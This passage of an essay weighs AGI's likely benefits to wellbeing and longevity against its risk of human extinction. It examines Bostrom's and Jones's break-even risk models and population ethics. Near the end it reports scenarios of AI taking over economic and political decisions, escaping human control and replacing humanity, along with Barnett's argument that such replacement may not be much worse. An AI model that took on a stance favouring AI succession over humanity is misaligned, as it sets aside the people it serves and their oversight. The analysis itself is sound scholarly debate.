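The evidence on unemployment looks bad for a future without work. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (Lucas et al., 2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. When people lost their jobs, their life satisfaction fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale. On average, they recovered only partly, even after they found work again. A second spell of unemployment hurt as much as the first.

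Half a point is about seven times what $100,000 added in the Swedish lottery, although the two studies are too different for an exact comparison. It is also unusual for a setback to last this long. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used 20 years of German data. They could not rule out that people adapt completely to divorce or even widowhood, but they found little sign that men adapt to unemployment.

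Lost pay probably doesn't explain all the harm from unemployment, because the harm continues after people find work again, although some of their new jobs may have paid less. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job also gives people a structure for the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. AGI could replace people's pay but leave them without these other benefits.

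Whether the harm would carry over depends on how much of it comes from being out of work while others have jobs. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they were no busier than before. If this was because nobody expected them to work any more, a large part of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a social expectation, and that part could disappear in a society where nobody needs a job. Life could still be very unpleasant in the years when some people have lost their jobs and others have not.

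Retired people have usually had a career to look back on, however, and they can still find it hard to fill the day. Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, looked at free time directly. Among 13,639 working Americans, satisfaction with life rose with free time up to about two hours a day and then stopped rising. In a second sample of 21,736 people, which included many without jobs, it was lower among those with a great deal of free time. Cassie Mogilner Holmes, one of the authors, puts the point at which more time stops helping at about five hours a day, according to Well+Good's *Is There a ‘Free-Time Sweet Spot’?*

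These effects are tiny. Free time accounted for less than half of one per cent of the differences in life satisfaction between people, and someone may have seven free hours a day because they are ill or lonely. The researchers also ran experiments in which people imagined having different amounts of free time. These are more useful for thinking about AGI because they suggest why a lot of free time might lower wellbeing. People who imagined having a lot of it felt unproductive, and their wellbeing dropped less if they imagined spending the time on something productive. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Holmes and her co-authors warn that whole days with nothing to do may leave people as unhappy as having too little time.

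The cash trials do not settle whether more wealth and free time would make people happier, because most recipients kept their jobs. Germans who received the money were no less likely to work. In the American trial, recipients came to see work as more important, according to OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study*. The findings apply better to a future in which people can afford to refuse a bad job than to one in which no employer needs their work.

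### Achievement and the experience machine

Even if people did adjust, and wealth and leisure made everyone happy, some philosophers would still think something important was missing, because they do not believe happiness is all that matters.

Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give people a lifetime of delightful illusions, and used it to argue that people care about more than their experiences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he gave three reasons for not entering the machine. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, but someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build.

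Fear of change may explain part of people's reluctance to enter the machine. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. When he told them almost nothing about their real lives, a little under half chose to stay, which suggests that many people care less about reality than Nozick supposed. But the rest were willing to give up a life they knew for one they knew almost nothing about, which is hard to explain if they cared only about happiness.

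Friends and mountains would still be real in a world with AGI, but AGI could weaken Nozick's first reason for refusing the experience machine, which is that people want to do things that make a difference. A biologist could still spend ten years looking for a cure, but if an AI could find it in an afternoon, her work would no longer be needed to save anyone.

Bostrom takes this worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He argues that sufficiently advanced technology would also remove the need for much of what people expect to do without jobs, such as exercising, taking up hobbies and spending more time with their children, because a pill could keep them fit and a robot might be better at bringing up a child. He still thinks a good deal of value would survive. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and appreciate beauty and truth more deeply. They could do things for their own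 sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players of games do. Ties to other people and to traditions would also preserve some purposes, such as singing at the wedding of a friend who wants you in particular to sing.

The philosopher John Danaher is more willing to see jobs disappear. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. He worries instead about automation in the rest of life, which could cut the connection between what people do and the good things that happen in the world. He proposes a "virtual utopia", where people pursue skill, craft and competition in activities with little at stake, as in games. It does not have to be inside a computer, and it differs from the experience machine because the players make real choices, acquire real skills and can lose to real opponents.

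Chess supports this up to a point. Computers have been better than the best human players since the late 1990s, and people still play and still care who the champion is. But chess never mattered for anything outside the game. A surgeon who took it up after losing her job might achieve a great deal, but no game could replace being needed by her patients. Someone who packs boxes ten hours a day has much less of this to lose. The objection therefore shows that an increase in happiness could overstate how much better off some people were, but not that a world without work would be worse overall.

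### Why health is the firmer ground

Cures for disease and early death avoid most of these difficulties. A person's recovery from cancer is worth no less when everyone else recovers too. People get used to some illnesses and disabilities, but they cannot get used to death, and a person who avoids an early death gains whatever the extra years contain. Such cures are also beneficial under each of the theories of welfare, because illness causes pain, frustrates people's wishes and stops them achieving things, and death ends all the good things in a life.

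Extra consumption still has some value. Suppose that a person's happiness averages 20 points above the level at which life is only just worth living (the figure is invented). If money causes the difference in happiness between richer and poorer Americans, a tenfold rise in income adds about four points. Over 40 years, that is worth as much as eight more years of life at the original level of happiness. A lifespan of 150, which Amodei thinks possible, would add about 75 years. If the person starts 40 points above the level at which life is just worth living, the extra income is worth only four more years. The happier people already are, the more a longer life matters compared with extra income.

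The comparison assumes that the added years would be healthy and that people would still find them worth living, so the question of purpose remains. It also assumes that AGI would produce the cures, because the American trial suggests that money alone does little for health in a rich country, at least within three years. The two benefits are harder to separate for someone living on $2,000 a year. Doubling that person's income costs only another $2,000, and they would spend much of it on food, clean water and medicine.

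## How much risk of extinction the benefits could outweigh

Step 3 of the argument is that the gains from AGI, weighted by probability, exceed the harms. One way to test this is to calculate the break-even risk, the highest probability of catastrophe at which building AGI has at least as much expected value as the alternative. The toy calculation used invented scores and gave a break-even risk of 6%. Two researchers have used measurable quantities instead. Bostrom counts years of life, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, counts consumption as well. Their break-even risks range from about 2% to over 99%, and much of the difference comes from how much longer they assume people would live.

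### Weighing years of life

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. A launch either kills everyone at once or succeeds. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left (roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

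Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, compared with 40 without it. Launching gives the higher expected number of years as long as *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula is:

break-even risk = 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

Here m0 is a person's yearly risk of death without AGI, and m1 is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is in each case, like the weights health economists use in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as 1. If the yearly risk of death never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so a life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an m0 of 2.5%. The fraction in the formula is therefore the value of the life a person can expect without AGI, divided by its value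 if the launch succeeds.

Smaller gains give a lower break-even risk. If success extended a person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would be 67%. Amodei thinks a lifespan of 150 is possible, which would give a 33-year-old 117 more years instead of 40, for a break-even risk of 66%.

The model treats the long life as certain once humanity has survived the launch, but the result does not depend much on that. If an AGI that spares humanity had only a one-in-ten chance of defeating ageing, and otherwise added nothing, survivors could still expect 176 years on average, and the break-even risk would be 77%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the break-even risk would be 25%.

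### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. He compares humanity instead to a heart patient deciding whether to have a bypass operation, because about 170,000 people already die every day. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on the day, but could give the patient many healthy years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent opponents of building superintelligence, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

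But the patient in his comparison has months to live, while the average person in his model has 40 years. A closer match would be a healthy 33-year-old who will die at 73 unless she has an operation today that would either kill her or let her live for centuries. She might reasonably accept a 5% risk of death, but it is much less clear that she should accept 90%.

"Everyone dies" also means different things in the two slogans. Without AGI, people die one at a time over the next century, and their children and grandchildren carry on. After a failed launch, nobody is left. A patient who dies in surgery leaves behind a family, a hospital and a world. Bostrom's formula gives no weight to this difference, because it counts only the years that people alive today will live. (The patient also gets to decide whether to have the operation, which raises the separate issue of consent.)

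### Impatience and caution

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life nine centuries from now matters as much to a person today as next year does. Many people would disagree, so Bostrom also considers discounting, which gives later years less weight. At his middle rate of 3% a year, the weight of a year of life halves for every 23 years a person has to wait for it.

Discounting has the same effect in the formula as a higher risk of death, so we can include it by adding the discount rate to both m0 and m1. The first column below gives Bostrom's figures, and the second gives the results with discounting.

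| What a successful launch brings | Break-even risk, all years equal | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 extra years | 33% | 15% |
| 20 extra years, and life twice as good | 67% | 58% |
| A life expectancy of 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, and life twice as good | 99% | 72% |

Bostrom's own discounted results are consistent with the 44%. If AI safety never improves, he finds that it is best to launch immediately if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

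Some philosophers think it irrational to care less about part of one's life merely because it comes later. But people may also value extra years less the more of them they already have. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. He represents this with γ (gamma), the curvature of utility. When γ is 0, every extra year is worth the same, and the higher γ is, the faster extra years lose value. A γ of 0.26, which he takes from health economics, lowers the 72% in the last row to about 61%.

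That is still a very high risk, but the evidence for 0.26 is weak in this setting because economists have never been able to observe people choosing between 40 and 1,400 years of life. With no discounting, a person would need a γ of about 0.97 to turn down a 1,400-year life that came with a 10% risk of death, and being that cautious is not necessarily a mistake.

### What people want besides a long life

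The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that the model describes what people want. He suggests that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would not answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%, but would think the question was mad. Bostrom could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Haggstrom calls this a kind of paternalism, and he does not support paternalism that exposes everyone to a 95% risk of death.

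Readers on LessWrong raised a related objection, that the model leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that care for relatives roughly cancels out. For example, an old woman who would gain from an early launch may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want to hurry for hers. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had put off.

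The reply about relatives is reasonable, but nothing on the other side cancels the wish that humanity should continue. Suppose that people value humanity's survival as much as 40 years of their own lives, so that the average person would only just be willing to die for it. This adds 40 years to the value of every outcome in which humanity survives, whether or not AGI is built. If success brings 1,400 years of life, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%. If success adds 20 years, it falls from 33% to 20%. So even a strong attachment to humanity's future makes little difference when the promised lifespan is long enough, unless people value that future at many centuries of their own lives.

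This is why some readers thought the conclusion followed too easily from the assumptions. If AGI could give people 1,400 years and nothing else could, hardly any risk would be too high, and the rest of the mathematics would add little. Bostrom does show that the break-even risk is considerable even for a gain of 20 years, at 33%. But that supports very different decisions from the 97% for a gain of 1,400 years, and the higher figure depends on medicine stopping ageing, which no treatment has yet done in humans.

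Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that the formula then does not distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Yet most people would consider such a launch an atrocity. The reader added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the 97% chance of extinction even worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

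Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out, for example, how the gains and losses are distributed. He also thought there might be reasons to treat a lottery that kills people differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected years of life were the same.

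The reply is correct about the formula, but Bostrom goes further in the paper's abstract, concluding that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". He bases that conclusion on the paper's more detailed models as well as the formula, and he limits all of them to the interests of existing people. He also writes that the analysis does not support any particular policy. A company that cited the 97% as a reason to launch would ignore these limits.

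The model may also be wrong about what failure would be like. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals would not necessarily kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher risk of losing control of AI than of extinction. But survivors might be much worse off than they are now, and some might live in conditions worse than death. The formula can't account for such conditions, because the worst outcome it includes is losing one's remaining years.

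### Weighing economic growth

In his first model, Jones measures the benefit of advanced AI in consumption rather than years of life. Society chooses how long to use the AI before stopping. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and brings a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. He sets *g* at 10%, about five times the normal American growth rate, and tries 1% and 2% for δ. He says that these risks are "completely made up" and meant only to show how the trade-off works. To keep the model simple, he treats the growth and the danger as arriving all at once, after which the survivors' consumption stays constant.

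The question is when to stop. Let u(c) be the welfare a person gets from a year of life at consumption level c, and let u′(c) be the extra welfare from one more dollar. Using the AI for one more year has an expected cost of δ · u(c), because with probability δ the person loses everything. The benefit is g · c · u′(c), because consumption rises by g · c dollars and each dollar adds u′(c). It is best to continue while the benefit is larger and stop when the two are equal:

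δ · u(c) = g · c · u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ · c · u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c) = g / δ

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The rule does not include the size of the population or the number of years survivors would enjoy their new wealth, because increasing either one multiplies the loss and the benefit equally.

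For the United States, Jones estimates v(c) at about 6. American economists typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, this comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10. A year of life is now worth six years of consumption, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough for v(c) to reach 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which v(c) already exceeds, so society should stop at once.

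In Jones's model, how long to continue at the 1% risk depends on γ, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, it adds a quarter as much.

| With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
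|---|---|---|---|
| Best number of years to use the AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Consumption at the end, compared with today | 55 times | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v(c) rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. For v(c) to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by that factor four times, to 55 times its starting level. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and by then the yearly risks have added up to a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, v(c) rises linearly with consumption, so a 57% increase in consumption is enough to raise v(c) from 6 to 10.

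The results are very sensitive to both δ and γ. If γ is 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none. Nobody can estimate to within a factor of two how dangerous a technology that does not yet exist will be, so the first model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making the decision.

There is also no agreement about γ. Jones says that economists mostly use values above 1, and he finds some of the implications of logarithmic utility (γ = 1) unappealing. But Killingsworth's data on Americans' happiness fit logarithmic utility. At first sight, this strengthens the case for accepting the risk.

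However, the same data suggest that a year of life is worth more than six years of consumption. Suppose a tenfold rise in income adds about four points of happiness, and the average life is 20 points (the same invented figure as before) above the level at which life is barely worth living. A year of life is then worth about 11.5 years of consumption. This is more than 10, so society should not use the AI even at a yearly risk of 1%. Surveys that find only a weak link between money and happiness therefore count against risking lives for growth, even if the link is logarithmic.

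### Why infinite wealth adds so little

In a second model, closer to Bostrom's, society takes the whole risk at once. Either AI kills everyone on the day people adopt it, or consumption grows at 10% a year from then on instead of 2%. Jones also considers an extreme case in which success makes consumption infinite immediately, and a case in which AI halves the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the break-even risks:

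| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For a γ of 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the break-even risk by only about two percentage points, because utility is then bounded. No amount of consumption can raise a person's welfare above a certain level, since each doubling of consumption adds half as much welfare as the last, and a series like 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never adds up to more than 1.

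In Jones's model, if consumption today counts as 1 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a γ of 2 gives a yearly welfare of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Someone with today's average consumption has a welfare of 6, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death. Infinite wealth would raise that to 7, so money can make life at most one-sixth better.

If the economy would otherwise stand still, getting from 6 to 7 would be worth an extinction risk of up to one-seventh, or 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually take people most of the way to 7. Under Jones's assumptions about discounting and mortality, that growth would provide half of the possible gain, so the break-even risk falls to 7.1%.

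Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would have infinite value, and any chance of it, however small, would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Most people would take this as a sign that the assumption is flawed. The assumption is also uncertain for very large finite incomes, because the surveys that support it cover ordinary ones. Incomes in the American data went up to a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and nobody knows whether the same pattern would hold for someone a thousand times richer. A bounded curve could fit the existing data almost as well as a logarithmic one.

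### What a longer life adds

Halving mortality affects the break-even risk far more than infinite wealth does. When γ is 2, halving mortality raises that risk from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that extra years of life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units". A person who faces a lower risk of dying from cancer can accept a higher risk of dying from AI and be no more likely to die overall. Extra wealth has to be converted into welfare before it can be compared with the risk of extinction, and most of it adds little welfare.

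Under Jones's formula, the break-even risk of extinction is about 26% if AI halves mortality but growth stays at the ordinary 2%. If AI also raises growth to 10%, the break-even risk rises by only three percentage points.

A life expectancy of 200 years would still require great advances against ageing. The model also starts from a life expectancy of 100, which is higher than in any country today. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people think the two are different, and that accounting for this could lower the break-even risks.

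### A much lower estimate

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate that the benefits could outweigh only a far smaller risk. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI has taken over the important economic and political decisions. The takeover either kills everyone immediately or leads to much faster growth, perhaps 30% a year. They count only gains in consumption, not longer lives.

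With a discount rate of 3%, logarithmic utility gives a break-even risk of 45%. Raising γ to 1.5 reduces it to 0.28%. (The paper's text gives this as 0.0028%, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) With a γ of 2, the break-even risk is about 1 in 87,000.

Part of the reason is that these economists assume life is already very good. In their model, life at a minimum level of consumption has zero welfare, the same as death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. People in this model already have more than 99% of the welfare that money could give them, so it would make little sense to risk it for more. Jones's break-even risks of 2 to 5% are more credible because he bases them on the value Americans actually place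 on safety.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate when humanity could accept *certain* extinction in exchange for faster growth. With a γ of 1.5, extinction would have to come at least 196 years after the takeover, but with logarithmic utility 42 years would be enough. These results depend heavily on discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after the first 196 years makes up only about 0.28% of the value of the future, so its loss looks small. Someone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people today would reject the calculation.

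The two economists give a reason why even small break-even risks might be too high. Evolution may have made people willing to risk their own lives because their children or relatives could survive them. Extinction leaves no such survivors, so a population that risked its existence as readily as individuals risk their lives would be less careful than it should be. This would help to explain why people react so differently to a dangerous job and a danger to everyone, but how natural selection shaped our attitudes does not settle what we ought to do.

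### Paying to reduce the risk

Building AGI would be better than not building it if the risk of extinction were below the break-even level, but reducing the risk further would still be worthwhile. If society would accept a 4% chance of extinction in return for the benefits, it should still prefer the same benefits with a 2% chance, and be willing to give up a great deal for that reduction.

The value economists place on preventing a death can be used to estimate how much to spend on reducing the risk. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. In 2025 Jones built a full model on this reasoning in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* For most of the assumptions he tried, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk,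 even without counting future generations. The right amount depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

Growiec and Prettner likewise conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. Their disagreement with Jones about γ matters much less here. Even with logarithmic utility, which in their model justifies taking a large risk of extinction, it would be worth spending a lot to reduce that risk. Someone who believes that the benefits of AGI are enormous has an especially strong reason to support this spending, because extinction would destroy those benefits too.

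### Years of life against wealth

Most of the gap between Bostrom's 97% and Jones's 4.9% comes from their different assumptions about lifespan. If AI raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, as in Bostrom's model, and everything else is as in Jones's second model, with a γ of 2 and growth of 10%, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of 72%. If growth stays at 2%, the formula gives 71%, so the unprecedented growth adds only one percentage point.

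Jones's work also limits what Bostrom can assume about the quality of life. In Bostrom's examples, life after AGI is two or ten times as good as it is now. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption could make life only one-sixth better. A life twice as good would have to come from something other than wealth, such as freedom from pain and depression, or pleasures that people cannot yet experience.

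The case for accepting a high risk depends mainly on medicine, above all on whether AGI would slow or stop ageing. Abundance alone could justify only a small risk, unless the value of extra wealth falls much more slowly as people get richer than Jones's middle assumptions imply. If AGI made everyone rich but people still died at the usual age, a 10% chance of extinction would be about twice what those assumptions allow.

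## Whose welfare counts: living people, future people and AI systems

The size of AGI's net benefit to humanity depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom gets a break-even risk of 97% by counting only the years that people alive today would live. If we also count people who might live later, the same facts about AI can favour a long delay. If AI systems have welfare too, a future without any humans might be the best outcome, or AGI might be a moral disaster even if every human gained from it.

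### People who do not exist yet

On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist count. On the total view, the sum of all welfare matters, including that of beings who will exist only if we act in a certain way. In *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, Carlsmith (2021) quotes and rejects the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for the person-affecting view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

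The best reason for Narveson's neutrality is that someone who never exists cannot miss anything. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Person-Affecting or Suffering-Focused?* illustrates this with a choice between curing malaria and creating any number of happy beings. If we cure malaria, the happy beings will never exist, but that harms nobody. If we create them instead, living people will go on suffering.

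The best reason for the total view comes from a puzzle about identity. Suppose one woman is pregnant, and a treatment would prevent her child from having a painful condition. Another woman wants to conceive. Any child she conceives this month will have the condition, but a child she conceives in the autumn will not. Most people think the second woman ought to wait, just as the first ought to have the treatment. Yet waiting makes no child better off, because a different child will exist instead of the one she would have had this month, whose life would have been worth living despite the condition.

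Derek Parfit, who made this "non-identity problem" famous, thought the change of identity should make no moral difference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains. The total view gives that answer directly, because the later child's life contains more welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, many moral philosophers gave up the person-affecting idea because of this problem. Carlsmith rejects it for a simpler reason. He thinks creating someone who will have a wonderful life does something very worthwhile for that person.

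The total view also has the unwelcome implication that enough extra people can make up for any loss in the quality of life, even if their lives are barely worth living. Parfit reports that Narveson found the total view repugnant and adopted the person-affecting view partly to avoid it. Other positions fall between the two. For example, *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes critical-level theories, which count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some baseline higher than zero.

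Decisions about AGI raise the non-identity problem on a huge scale, because they would change when people have children and with whom. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that each choice would lead to a different set of people, so such a decision would typically make no future person better or worse off. A person-affecting view would therefore imply almost the same conclusion about AGI whether it counted only living people or also counted future people who will exist whatever we do.

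### The cost of delay and the cost of extinction

Bostrom's 2003 paper starts from the premise that stars are already wasting energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that future technology could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he gives a lower estimate of more than 10 trillion possible lives lost a second, based on 10 billion biological humans per star.

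Bostrom argues that, on the total view, preventing extinction matters more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to make an overwhelming case for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and extinction would lose all of that time, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would lose only years or decades.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how lopsided the comparison is. Suppose that a civilisation could use these resources for *T* = 1 billion years and would produce the same amount of welfare in each of them. Let *p* be the probability that it survives to do so, and *d* the number of years by which it starts late. Then:

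expected value = p × (T − d)

If *p* is 90%, raising it to 91% is worth a delay of d as long as 0.91 × (T − d) is greater than 0.90 × T, which is true for any delay up to about 11 million years. Bostrom writes that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and he concludes that utilitarians can replace "maximise expected welfare" with "minimise existential risk".

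The argument doesn't require utilitarianism. Someone who thinks a good life includes friendship, beauty and noble character as well as happiness would reach the same conclusion if they also thought that more such lives are always better and that it doesn't matter when they are lived. But the argument depends on humanity having a very long future after AGI. Suppose other dangers gave humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, both before and after AGI. Reducing the risk from AGI by one percentage point would then justify only about 110 years of delay. That is still longer than most people live, so the case for accepting a long delay holds even on a much more pessimistic view of the future than Bostrom's.

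### Two calculations by one author

The 2003 paper also contains an early form of the case for speed that Bostrom made in 2026. He first supposes that nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. Someone who holds the person-affecting view should then regard extinction as each living person losing about 40 years of life. That would be a terrible disaster, but Bostrom thinks it would be comparable in size to poverty, hunger and disease.

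He then argues that it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough against ageing in our lifetimes below 1%. If people alive today could have enormously long and happy lives, they have far more to lose both from extinction and from waiting, because they have to be alive when the breakthrough comes. A total utilitarian does not face this conflict, because on that view it makes no difference whether the people who enjoy the future are alive now or born later.

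Suppose launching AGI today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and ten more years of safety work would reduce this to 9%. At the present death rate, roughly 7.5% of people now alive would die during those ten years. The table is based on the assumption that a successful launch would prevent nearly all such deaths.

| | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | A billion years of civilisation | The chance of each living person to benefit |
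| Expected share secured by launching now | 90% | 90% |
| Expected share secured by waiting ten years | 91% | 84% |
| Cut in risk needed to justify the wait | About a millionth of a percentage point | About 7 percentage points |

On the total view, humanity should wait to launch AGI, and on the person-affecting view it should go ahead, even though both sides assume the same risk of extinction and the same number of deaths. Further research on AI safety or medicine would not settle this disagreement.

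Haggstrom finds the 2026 paper's focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the welfare of people in the far future. But the two papers are consistent, because each works out what follows from a different view of whose welfare counts. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal perspective, but left this out to avoid making the 2026 paper even longer. He thinks the person-affecting view might be part of a more complicated theory that is closer to the truth.

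However, these arguments can't be combined. If AGI is worth the risk because trillions of people could one day flourish, then by the same standard a ten-year delay does almost no harm. The argument that we must hurry because people are dying every day depends on a different standard, one that doesn't count those trillions.

### What would be bad about extinction

The two views also differ over what makes extinction bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state of there being nobody left. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is bad as well, because of everything that will then never happen. (A third group, the pro-extinctionists, think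 it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most of them would oppose killing anyone to achieve this.)

Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, to stop having children. Humanity goes extinct over the next 120 years without anyone dying early. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. Sidgwick, a classical utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

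Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two catastrophes is much greater than the difference between peace and the first catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. An equivalence theorist would treat the last 1% of deaths as no worse than any other 1%.

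But a person can hold an equivalence view and still consider extinction by AI unimaginably terrible, as Torres does. More than eight billion people would die, and those who saw it coming might suffer more than the victims of other disasters, because they could not take comfort in knowing that others would live on. The further losses from extinction need not be losses of total welfare. Some philosophers regret that humanity would leave its science unfinished, or that nobody would be left to sing, dance or tell jokes.

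People can also disagree about what "extinction" means. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On these definitions, an AI that killed every member of our species and carried on without us might not have caused human extinction. Two people who agree that we must avoid extinction could therefore want very different futures.

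### Whether AI successors could replace the loss

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the usual case for delaying AI depends on this ambiguity. If an asteroid wiped out all complex life on Earth, no later civilisation would follow, so the loss of future welfare would be as large as Bostrom calculated. But an AI that wiped out humanity would still exist. It might spread through the galaxy and build a civilisation of beings with experiences and preferences, and a utilitarian has no reason to value a human's happiness above an equal amount in a machine. Barnett concludes that people who want to delay AI to protect the long-term future usually rely on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason.

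He thinks it would be unacceptable for AI to kill everyone, because that would be terrible for the people who died. But he points out that each generation already dies and is replaced by another, and he doubts that replacement by AI would be much worse when judged impartially. If the objection to extinction is the harm to living people, their interest in cures and longer lives has to count too, which again supports the person-affecting case for developing AI quickly.

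Critics reply that Barnett assumes without proving that an AI civilisation would have welfare, when nobody knows whether it would be conscious. If it were not, the universe might contain a great deal of activity and no welfare. Barnett answers that, according to most theories, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, not on whether it is made of living cells. He also thinks AI could turn out to have either more welfare than humans or less.

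A related reply is that our grandchildren will probably share many of our values, because they will share our genes and much of our culture, whereas an AI that had escaped human control might fill the galaxy with something worthless. Barnett thinks people who argue this underrate how much AI systems learn from human writing and overrate humans, who spend most of their money on themselves and their families and rarely try to maximise the world's welfare.

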